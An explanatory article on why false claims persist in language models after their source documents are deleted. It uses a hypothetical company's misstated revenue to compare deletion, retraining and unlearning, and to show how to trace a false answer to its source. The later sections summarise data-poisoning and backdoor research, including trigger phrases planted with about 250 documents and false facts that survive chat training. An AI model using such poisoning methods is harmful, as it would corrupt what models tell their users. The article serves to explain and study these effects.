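# Misinformation that persists in language models after its removal from training data

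## What deletion means when a model has already been trained

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on trillions of words, most of them from the web, which contains invented figures, mistaken reports and statements that someone later corrected. A model can pick up a false claim from this text and go on repeating it after the developer has deleted the documents it came from. Once training ends, the model no longer uses those documents, so deleting one changes a stored file but not the model.

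A hypothetical company, Norvane Freight, reports annual revenue of $4.2 billion. After a fraud comes to light, it restates the figure as $3.1 billion, but 1,000 web pages still carry the first number. A developer wants to remove the false $4.2 billion figure from a model that was trained on those pages.

### How training turns text into weights

A training program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose a page reads "Norvane Freight reported revenue of $4.2 billion" and the model has reached the dollar sign. The program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually comes next and computes a penalty of −log *p*, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. It then adjusts each of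 the model's weights very slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they contain everything the model has learned. The program repeats this process passage by passage through the whole body of text.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that models do not retain copies of their training data. This is right in the sense that nobody could open the weights and find a page there. But models do memorise part of their training text exactly or nearly so, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

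A model's weights cannot store all of its training text word for word. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the models could hold. GPT-type models held about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights holds roughly 3 gigabytes. One such model, Olmo 7B, went through 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) converts this to 23.7 terabytes, more than 7,000 times what the model could hold. The comparison is rough because text compresses well and the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had only 1.5 billion weights, but the gap is too wide for the weights to keep most pages whole. Morris and colleagues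 found that once a model's capacity is full, it memorises less of each sample and relies more on patterns that many samples share, such as a revenue figure that appears on 1,000 pages.

Pages are also not stored in separate parts of the weights, since every page adjusts the same numbers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for where a model recalls a single fact. A model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 or 36 in the two models they studied. Using 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for a set of layers that still gave the right answer when the layers in between received data about somebody else. The sets averaged about six layers in one model and eight in the other. In roughly 80% of cases, a different set could also produce the answer,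 although they could not tell whether the model ever uses this second set without this interference.

Disabling a model's recall of a fact in one question format can also leave its recall in other formats largely intact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, identified the components behind one fact in one question format and switched them off. In a test on countries' official languages, accuracy on that fact fell by 29% to 89% in that format and changed by at most 8% in others.

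*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It describes single neurons that act as access points to everything a model has learned about one named entity, so that suppressing the neuron stops the model from recalling facts about that entity but not about others. The effect was clear in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and weaker in the others. But even a perfect "Norvane neuron" would correspond to the company rather than to any page about it, so silencing it would take away the restated $3.1 billion figure along with the false one.

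### Four operations that people call deletion

Since no part of the weights corresponds to a document, "delete it" can mean several different operations on different objects.

| Operation | Live web | Stored training data | Model already trained | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a web page | Page disappears | No change | No change | Still learns from the page if the developer holds an earlier copy |
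| Dataset deletion | No change | Document disappears | No change | Trains without the document |
| Retraining | No change | No further change | No change; stays in use until the developer withdraws it | Is the product of the operation |
| Unlearning | No change | No change | Weights change | Learns the claim again if the data still contain it |

Removing a page from the web has the least effect, because developers train on archives rather than the live web. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, makes up about 76% of the open training corpus Dolma 3 Mix. A copy already in a corpus stays there after the publisher takes the page down. The takedown does help with a model that uses retrieval, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question, because the model can no longer fetch that page.

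Dataset deletion removes documents from the stored training data. Companies are fairly open about its limits when the data belong to their own users. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells users that a deleted chat will not train future models but stays in models it has already trained and in training runs under way. LinkedIn said in 2024 that when members opt out of AI training, their choice does not affect training that has already happened (Fortune, 2024). Deleting a web page about Norvane from a dataset likewise does not remove its influence from models already trained on it.

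Retraining means training a new model from scratch on the data that remains after the unwanted documents are deleted. It guarantees that the deleted documents have had no influence on the new weights, so researchers often call it the "gold standard". However, retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive, and it removes the influence of only those documents that someone managed to identify. A retrained model can also generate content that resembles what was removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model might still produce from what it learned about phone numbers in general.

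Unlearning is any procedure that alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain documents or claims. Researchers use the term loosely. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, list the methods published under that name: lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling the model's internal representations, overwriting one answer with another, and training the model to refuse. Some papers even include filters outside the model, which leave its weights unchanged. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for procedures that produce a model close to one retrained without a precisely listed set of documents, called the forget set. They have a point about evidence. A model that refuses to discuss Norvane's revenue passes a test that only checks the output for "$4.2 billion". But a retrained model might have answered the question, and the refusal doesn't show what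 the weights still hold.

### Why a repeated claim survives the loss of one document

How much does a single document matter to a model? Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a way to measure it. Train many models on a dataset *D* that includes example *i*, train many more on *D* without it, and compare how often each group gives the example's own answer *yᵢ* to its own input *xᵢ*:

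> memorisation of *i* = P(*yᵢ* given *xᵢ*, after training on *D*) − P(*yᵢ* given *xᵢ*, after training on *D* without *i*)

The probabilities account for randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. Unusual examples get high scores. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph labeled "chair". A model will label that photograph "chair" if it was trained on it, but almost never otherwise.

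The probabilities in this Norvane example are made up. If a single page carried the $4.2 billion figure, models trained with it might complete the sentence that way 70% of the time, and models trained without it 1% of the time. The page's score would be 0.69, and deleting it would be worthwhile. If 1,000 pages carried the figure, models might give it 95% of the time whether they were trained on all 1,000 or on 999, so each page would score zero. Scores for single documents therefore don't measure the joint effect of a group, since these scores add up to zero even though removing all the pages together would lower the probability to about 1%.

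Cross-influence replaces the example's own question with a different one, *j*:

> influence of *i* on *j* = P(*yⱼ* given *xⱼ*, after training on *D*) − P(*yⱼ* given *xⱼ*, after training on *D* without *i*)

Here *i* could be one news story about Norvane and *j* a question about the size of the largest freight companies. The measure detects influence when information is rare. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) found 1,462 test images in one collection whose classification depended strongly on particular training images, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on just one. When many documents supply the same information, the measured influence of each approaches zero.

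Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied both measures to text. They trained 400 models on each of three datasets, gave each model a random quarter of the documents, and scored each document by how much better the models that had trained on it predicted its tokens than the models that had not. An old news report in capital letters scored 0.65. Two near-identical posts about new stock options, one on Digital Realty Trust and one on Abercrombie & Fitch, each scored about 0.04. Among about 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate (a passage that repeats another with small changes), the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. This is because models that count as not having seen a document may still have trained on its near-duplicates. If the data had contained 1,000 copies of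 the Norvane story, every model would have trained on about 250 of them.

Those models were tiny by current standards, at 112 million weights, and went over their data 60 times. Their exact scores will not carry over to a commercial model, but the effect of duplicates will. Repetition is also common. A tool that searches for repeated passages flagged some in 14.3% of the web documents that *SwaFlow* used.

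*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two very similar examples, unlike anything else in the data, will both score low even if the model has memorised both. So a score of zero for a Norvane page means that deleting this page alone would have no effect, but the model may still have absorbed the figure thoroughly.

### Removing the documents or removing the claim

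Triantafillou and colleagues build on these measures to separate two goals that are usually both called "unlearning". The first, which they call untraining, is to remove the influence of the listed documents, *S*. The target is a model trained on *D* without *S*. The second is to remove the whole concept that those documents express, and they reserve the word unlearning for this goal. Its target is a model trained on *D* without *S*-full, which is every document in *D* that expresses the concept, listed or not. Either procedure succeeds if its results are statistically hard to tell apart from its target. A common formal definition of untraining compares the procedure with training on *D* without *S*. The probability of any outcome under either process must be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ, for small ε and δ.

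Suppose the developer finds only 300 of the 1,000 Norvane pages. Perfect untraining would produce a model equivalent to one trained on the other 700, which would still output $4.2 billion. That result meets the definition of untraining. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that when the listed examples have little influence on the model's predictions for those examples or for others, the correct untraining procedure is to leave the model unchanged. The developer wants to achieve the second goal, but a list of 300 pages is enough only for the first.

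The two goals coincide when the list is complete, but it seldom will be for a widely repeated claim. A search for "$4.2 billion" misses both a table that gives revenue in thousands of dollars and a profile that calls Norvane larger than a rival with sales of $3.8 billion. Methods built for complete lists work poorly with partial ones. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of corrupted training data by Goel and co-workers, in which such methods failed "catastrophically" when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

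An algorithm could try to generalise from the 300 pages to the rest, but a partial list does not define the concept, because those pages are equally examples of the false figure, of Norvane, of freight companies and of earnings reports. News of the restatement is also hard to classify. An article saying that Norvane cut its revenue from $4.2 billion to $3.1 billion contains both the false figure and its correction, so a developer who counts it as part of the concept removes the correction too. Yoon and colleagues regard such boundaries as policy choices that cannot be determined from any dataset. That seems right for a false claim, because somebody has to decide what the model should say about Norvane afterwards. Removal alone does not supply the correct number. Replacing the false figure with $3.1 billion is knowledge editing, which has a different standard of success.

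*Revisiting the Past* (2025) had already separated data-level from concept-level unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues reply that those labels could describe either the input to an algorithm or its result, since an algorithm given a list of documents may change nothing, remove the influence of those documents, or remove an entire concept. But they use "unlearning" for concept removal, while Yoon and colleagues, writing in the same year, want to reserve the word for the removal of listed documents. A developer who says a model has "unlearned" the Norvane figure could therefore mean either, and readers can find out which by asking what documents were left out of the comparison model's training data.

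## Tracing a false answer to its source

Before anyone deletes documents or alters a model, they need to know where the false answer came from. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude combines what its model learned in training with text that other software adds to the question. If an analyst asks about Norvane Freight and gets $4.2 billion, the figure has five possible sources:

- the weights, because the model learned the figure in training
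- a retrieved page, because the assistant searched the web and found a site that still carries the old figure
- the assistant's memory, a set of notes from the user's past chats that the software adds to later ones
- the user's own prompt, as in "Why did Norvane's revenue rise to $4.2 billion?"
- invention on the spot, because a model that has learned nothing about Norvane can still produce a plausible number

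The remedies differ. Unlearning does nothing about a note in memory, and deleting the note does nothing about the weights.

### Search and memory

The easiest check is to ask the same question with web search off and then with it on. If the false figure appears with search off and no files attached, the model can produce it without a web page, but the other four sources remain possible. If it appears only with search on, a web page is the likely source, and the analyst can look for the figure in the pages the assistant cites. A correct answer with search on is not evidence about the weights, because the model may have copied the right figure from a page.

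The analyst should run this check in the product where the error appeared, since products handle the same web content differently. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and the AI summaries above search results on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, while the search summaries did worse.

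The next step is to repeat the question in a session without memory. Opening a new chat or deleting the old one is not enough, because memory can persist through both. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so removing one fully requires deleting both the memory and the chat it came from. A file saved from the chat also remains after the chat is deleted, as OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains. Claude's current memory likewise keeps entries that Claude made from a deleted chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version for Enterprise customers drops deleted chats from memory within 24 hours.

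In ChatGPT, a clean session is a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option. The user has to select this option before the chat starts, since a temporary chat can otherwise draw on existing memories. In Claude, it is an incognito chat, which Anthropic says neither uses memory nor adds to it. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* gives a default retention period of 30 days for these chats, which matters to an analyst who pastes in confidential accounts.

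If the false figure disappears in the clean session and returns in an ordinary one, memory is the likely source, and the user can look for the entry in the settings. ChatGPT lists sources below some personalised answers, but OpenAI cautions that the list may omit things that shaped the response. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word its web searches, so a search in an ordinary session tests memory and retrieval together. The search-on check is therefore worth repeating in a clean session.

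### Wording and repetition

A false answer can come from the question itself. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends testing chatbots with "leading" and "malign actor" prompts as well as innocent ones, on the grounds that some users want their assumptions confirmed and others want help spreading a falsehood. An analyst can similarly compare the original question, which contains the $4.2 billion figure, with a neutral one such as "What was Norvane Freight's revenue last year?" If the model gives the figure only in response to the original question, the figure came from the prompt.

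A false answer that changes with the wording may still come from the weights. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can lose a fact in one question format and keep it in others, so the analyst should try several neutral wordings, including an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

Assistants usually choose each token partly at random, which makes a single answer weak evidence. If a model gives the false figure with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers all miss it is

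> (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a figure appears in 5% of a model's answers, there is about a 36% chance that none of 20 answers will contain it. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 59 answers.

A learned figure is more likely to recur than an invented one, although a model can make the same guess every time. A useful control is to ask about several freight companies that do not exist. If the model gives $4.2 billion for them too, the figure is probably its usual guess for a freight company rather than something it learned about Norvane. A learned figure can also be mistaken for an invented one, since a weakly learned figure may appear only occasionally among other numbers.

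The samples should come close together in time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of them by hand. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes many accurate answers, some outdated information presented as current, and a handful of clear inconsistencies. Asking daily is a good way to measure what users get, but it is a poor way to tell a learned figure from an invented one, because web pages change over ten weeks and the model behind a product can change too.

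### Searching the training data

Repeated answers can show that a model tends to give a particular figure, but not which training text it came from. When the developer has published the training data, anyone can search it for the figure. A search engine called infini-gram sorts every position in a body of text alphabetically by the words that follow it, which puts all copies of a phrase next to each other. The software then finds them by repeatedly halving the range, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 halvings.

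*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed search index that covers 46 terabytes of text from two public training datasets (the Pile and DCLM-baseline) and three Common Crawl archives from early 2025. Anyone can use its public web page to count exact matches for a phrase and retrieve the documents that contain it, usually within seconds.

OLMoTrace starts from the model's answer and finds the longest stretches that occur word for word in the training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It works with the Olmo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes their training data. It keeps the stretches made of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each of these, it fetches up to ten documents and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. The process takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

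A match proves that the words were in the training data but not that they caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. For example, when the programmer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 for his own conference biography, the model falsely wrote that he had co-founded the company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. Willison (2025) recounts in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* that none of the documents OLMoTrace highlighted had anything to do with him. One match was the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a page about another man. The tool had found where stock phrases occurred but not the source of the false claims, which may not have come from any document.

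Finding no match proves even less, because a small change in wording is enough to break one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. OLMoTrace also rejects matches with a full stop in the middle, a rule that may split company figures such as "$4.2 billion" at the decimal point. Searching for the figure directly, in several forms, is safer.

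Influence functions come closer to measuring cause. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes them as estimating how much a single training document shaped an answer, and reports on two researchers who used them to study where a model's social reasoning comes from. Liu and colleagues thought the method needed too much computation to run over trillions of tokens.

### A nonsense phrase in successive models

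Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, but researchers can sometimes trace a claim if its wording is odd enough. One example is "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a real technique. The phrase arose when the digitisation of two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in the next. It appeared again in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

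Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, gave models snippets of the original papers and checked whether the models continued them with the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" or with something sensible. Two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not produce the term. GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Witzenberger explained in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that the team could roughly date the contamination from the change between the older models and GPT-3. They then compared what was publicly known about each model's training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely route.

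A model is very unlikely to produce this phrase by chance several times, which is strong evidence that it wasn't invented. Repetition of a round revenue figure would not rule out invention in the same way. It is less certain when the phrase entered the training data, because GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and the smaller model could have been trained on the phrase without retaining it. Continuing a passage from an old paper also doesn't show that a model would recommend the technique to a biologist who asks for advice.

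Snoswell and colleagues thought the phrase would be nearly impossible to remove. Common Crawl holds millions of gigabytes of data, more than most researchers can process, and developers will not disclose exactly what they trained on. A keyword filter would also delete legitimate references to the phrase, including the investigators' own article, just as a filter for "$4.2 billion" would delete news of Norvane's restatement. The size of the data is now less of an obstacle, since Xu and colleagues estimate that 1,500 machines could index all of Common Crawl in 19 hours. Developers would still have to decide which copies to delete.

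### What a published correction changes

Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots on fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published articles about them. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before its article on the claim and 6 after. The models that made them included ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini.

Full Fact does not say how many claims it tested at either stage, so the counts behind this apparently large improvement cannot be converted into error rates. Individual claims are more informative. Four models accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real before the fact check, and Full Fact lists two of them, both versions of Gemini, as still doing so afterwards. Four models also misidentified footage of a September 2025 march as showing one held in May 2026, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro appears on the later list.

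Full Fact does not report whether web search was on, which makes the sources of these errors hard to identify. Some of them probably did not come from the models' weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, came out in 2025, so it could not have learned in training about a march in May 2026. Grok's statement that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York seems more likely to have come from old weights, since he took office only in January 2026.

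A correction can work within hours when an assistant uses retrieval. The software adds the correction to the model's input, and the probability of each next token depends on that input as well as on the weights. An article reporting that Norvane restated its revenue to $3.1 billion makes "3.1" much more likely to come next. The weights don't change, so the model can give the earlier figure of $4.2 billion again once the user turns search off and the article is no longer in the input.

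Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models did poorly when they judged political claims from built-in knowledge. Curated fact-check summaries raised their score from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect, without any change to the weights. Live search is a harder test because it has to find the correction among all the pages that repeat the claim. According to NewsGuard, the Pravda network, a pro-Russian propaganda operation, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim.

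### Five patterns for one wrong figure

The results below are made up to show what the analyst might find by running the checks on the $4.2 billion answer. They assume that the original question contained the figure only in the prompt case, and that a web search finds the restated figure in every case except the retrieval case.

| True source | Ordinary chat, original question, search off | Clean session, original question, search off | Clean session, neutral question, search off, 20 times | Clean session, neutral question, search on |
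|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion in 17 of 20 | $3.1 billion |
| Retrieved page | No figure | No figure | No figure in 20 of 20 | $4.2 billion, citing an old page |
| Memory | $4.2 billion | No figure | No figure in 20 of 20 | $3.1 billion |
| Prompt | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion | No figure in 20 of 20 | $3.1 billion |
| Invention | $4.2 billion | $2.7 billion | 11 different figures | $3.1 billion |

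Real results will be harder to interpret, partly because more than one source can supply the same false answer. If both the weights and an old page supply $4.2 billion, the figure appears in every column. After the publisher corrects the page, the last column changes to $3.1 billion, but the 17 out of 20 result does not change. An analyst who tests only with search on will think the problem is solved.

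A pattern that points to the weights also needs the control with non-existent companies, to rule out a guess the model would make for any company. If the model is an Olmo model, the analyst can then search its training data for the figure in its various forms. Finding it on 1,000 pages about Norvane would be strong but circumstantial evidence that the model learned it there. With a closed model, the analyst can only send the prompts and the counts to the developer, who can search the data.

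## How false claims are absorbed and how long they last

Whether a model learns Norvane's $4.2 billion figure depends on how many pages carry it, how much their wording varies, what the model has already learned and when in training the pages appear. How long the model retains the figure depends largely on the text it trains on afterward. Researchers study both by planting invented claims in training data, so they can control the model's exposure to each claim and test later whether the model still retains it.

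### Claims that conflict with common knowledge

In an early experiment at Google DeepMind, described in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) wrote five absurd claims and called the collection "Outlandish". One was that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. The researchers worded each claim in about 200 ways, always placing the same few keywords, such as "Uranus", "79" and "toilet", where the model would not have predicted them.

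Sun and colleagues inserted the claims while fine-tuning PaLM-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on ordinary instructions with answers. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage of training on selected examples. Each training step used two examples, and at some steps a false claim replaced one of them. After the last insertion, they continued training on ordinary examples alone while measuring how often the model still predicted the keywords.

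Recall fell quickly at first and then levelled off. After only ten insertions, the model still predicted some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. When the insertions were spread out, one every 1,200 steps was enough for perfect recall. Claims lasted in models with 128 million to 24 billion weights. According to the paper's abstract, they survive for tens of thousands of steps, although most of the detailed results cover about 10,000. At two examples per step, that is about 20,000 examples, far fewer than pretraining uses.

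Sun and colleagues also put the same keywords into sensible passages and into scrambled versions of the claims. Neither lasted nearly as long in the model, so they concluded that claims last longest when they contradict common knowledge but still make sense as sentences. It is unclear how this applies to a wrong revenue figure, which is false but plausible. The closest case they tested was an existing set of false facts with one-word answers, which lasted for thousands of steps after each was inserted 100 times.

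The weight changes suggest why ordinary training did so little to weaken the false claims. Sun and colleagues compared the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between the changes from two successive blocks of insertions of a false claim was 0.88. Between the changes from a false claim and those from the ordinary examples, it was 0.003, so training on one hardly disturbed the other.

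This led them to an erasure method. Every 500 steps, they kept the largest 15% of the changes made to the weights over those steps and reversed the rest. Ordinary examples far outnumbered false ones, so they presumably accounted for most of the largest changes. Keyword prediction fell to almost zero and performance on the ordinary task barely suffered, whether a false claim appeared every 800 steps or every 25.

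The method does not require knowing which examples are false. But it ran during the contaminated training and needs the weights from before each stretch of exposure, so it is not a way to clean a finished model. Keyword prediction is also a narrow test. A model could fail to produce "Uranus" at the right point in a sentence and still answer that mammals came from another planet. A follow-up paper, *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (Sun, 2025), used a form of pruning for a different purpose. The pruning reduced the spread of a new fact into unrelated answers while letting the model keep the fact.

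### When true and false statements compete

Most false claims on the web appear alongside true statements on the same subject. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied the effect of such mixtures in continual pretraining, which is further training of an existing model on new text. They used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights and 52 questions, such as which animal runs fastest. Each question had a well-established correct answer (cheetah) and a plausible false one (tiger). They wrote passages giving one answer or the other in the style of news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic papers, and varied the share that gave the false answer.

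To measure what a model had learned, they compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers:

> preference = log P(correct answer given the question) − log P(false answer given the question)

If a model gives the correct answer, "cheetah", a probability of 0.2 and the false answer, "tiger", a probability of 0.6, its preference is about −1.1. A negative preference means that the false answer is more likely than the correct one. The researchers also sorted the models' written answers into correct, false and ambiguous.

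| Share of passages giving the false answer | Share of false responses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% in the largest model |

The abstract gives the 55% figure for cases where "50–100%" of passages are false, but the detailed results reach it only at 90%. Ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the models were switching to the false answer rather than becoming unsure. The switches tended to be abrupt and to follow long stretches of no change. When every passage was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

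These percentages are the false share of statements about the tested facts, because the training text contained nothing else. A 10% share therefore means nine true statements for every false one, not that a tenth of a web archive was false. For Norvane, the comparable number is the false share among pages that give its revenue. If 1,000 pages give the false figure of $4.2 billion and 250 give the correct figure of $3.1 billion, that share is 80%, even though all 1,250 pages are a minute part of the training data.

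Prior knowledge may have given the models some protection, since no more than a third of their responses were false when half the passages gave the false answer. But it did not protect them reliably. Churina and colleagues found the largest shifts on concrete, common facts, while specialised or dated facts shifted less. Ou, Yao and colleagues, in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, also found that a model's existing knowledge influences how it acquires new knowledge. Neither result settles the Norvane case, in which the model may have been trained on the false figure long before any page carried the correct one.

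### How many documents it takes

Training on more documents makes a model more likely to treat a false claim as true, but with diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts while varying the number of documents per fact. The model treated the facts as true 8% of the time after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500.

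In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a steeper rise with a simpler kind of claim. They trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and checked whether the false capital then scored higher than the true one. In two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the false capital scored higher in 54.5% of cases after 500 statements per country and in every case after 1,000. In three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, it scored higher in at least 98% of cases after only 128 statements, although two of those results come from single runs. This test is also easier to meet than one that requires a model to treat a claim as true across a range of questions.

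Both experiments trained a finished model on concentrated false text. In pretraining, the same number of documents would be scattered among billions of others, but a larger training set does not necessarily dilute their effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to poison the model, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

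However, the documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, not to repeat a false fact. A trigger phrase is rare, so nothing else in the data teaches the model what should follow it, whereas a false claim about the capital of France has to compete with every page that names Paris. Norvane's false figure falls between these cases because it had almost no competition until the company restated its revenue. The result is a good reason not to dismiss 1,000 pages as too few to matter, but it does not show that 250 would be enough to teach a false fact. Even for triggers, the number of documents needed may vary. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to planted text depends on how far training has progressed as well as on the size of the model.

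False statements without a trigger can also survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which contained false or biased comparisons, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. After chat training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers on questions they had not seen. The planted text was large for what it taught, with 100 million tokens for about 100 comparisons. The paper also reports an effect at 0.001% of the data, but only for a trigger that produces gibberish.

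In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on PSNet, a US government health agency's site. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the false text made up 0.001% of the data, which would be 10 million tokens in a dataset of a trillion, and raised harmful completions by 4.8% on prompts designed to provoke them. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so they would not have revealed the problem. The study measured harmful medical content in general, so it is weak evidence of how many pages it takes for a model to absorb a single false claim.

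### Wording and timing

Repeating one sentence has different effects from restating a claim in many ways. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated a statement in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences.

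Lenient grading accepted any answer that contained the fact, while strict grading required a correct answer to the question, for example that a Zorvathine container would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. After training on repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, which means the models could often recite a fact without being able to use it. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Longer training on the repeated statements did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact.

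Training on 1,000 copies of one Norvane press release might teach a model to complete the sentence containing the figure, while 1,000 differently worded articles would make it more likely to use the figure in an analysis. Warnings on the pages may not help much. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that clear signs that training documents were false weakened what the model learned from them only when the claims were egregious.

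There is less direct evidence on how the timing of a false claim in training affects whether it lasts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented facts and found that performance stalled before the models acquired precise knowledge. During the stall, the models were forming the internal circuits they later used for recall. A page that appears before those circuits exist may therefore have less lasting effect than the same page would later. A page near the end of training is also followed by less text that could overwrite what the model learned from it.

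### What later training does to a claim

Later text can weaken a claim in two ways. Text on the same question weakens it directly. Each time the model trains on "Norvane's revenue was $3.1 billion", the probability of "3.1" rises, and "4" becomes less likely because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Text on other subjects weakens the claim only when it happens to change weights that the claim depends on.

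Tian and Rizoiu compared two kinds of further training on a model that had learned false capitals from 1,000 false statements per country, despite also training on 465 true ones. After further training on geography that left out the affected countries, the number of prompts on which the model gave the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. After the same amount of training on true statements about those countries, the model preferred the true capital in 163 of 165 comparisons, up from 14 without those statements.

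That background text was a small set of repeated statements, but new background text did little better. In single runs with two larger models, new background text left 11 of 12 false assertions in place in one model and all 12 in the other. True statements removed all 12 in both models, and the false capitals did not reappear in factual tests after another 512,000 tokens of unrelated text.

In other experiments, what a model had learned faded without direct correction. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The behaviour weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the planted examples into the earlier training. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares how often an open model called Comma and a continually pretrained version of it reproduce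 exact wording. The share of outputs containing a copied passage of at least 50 tokens fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. A third of the new training mix came from the original data, which probably helped preserve those passages.

Whether a model retains a claim can depend more on the form of later training text than on the form in which the model first learned the claim. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one invented fact and then ten others, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after both stages.

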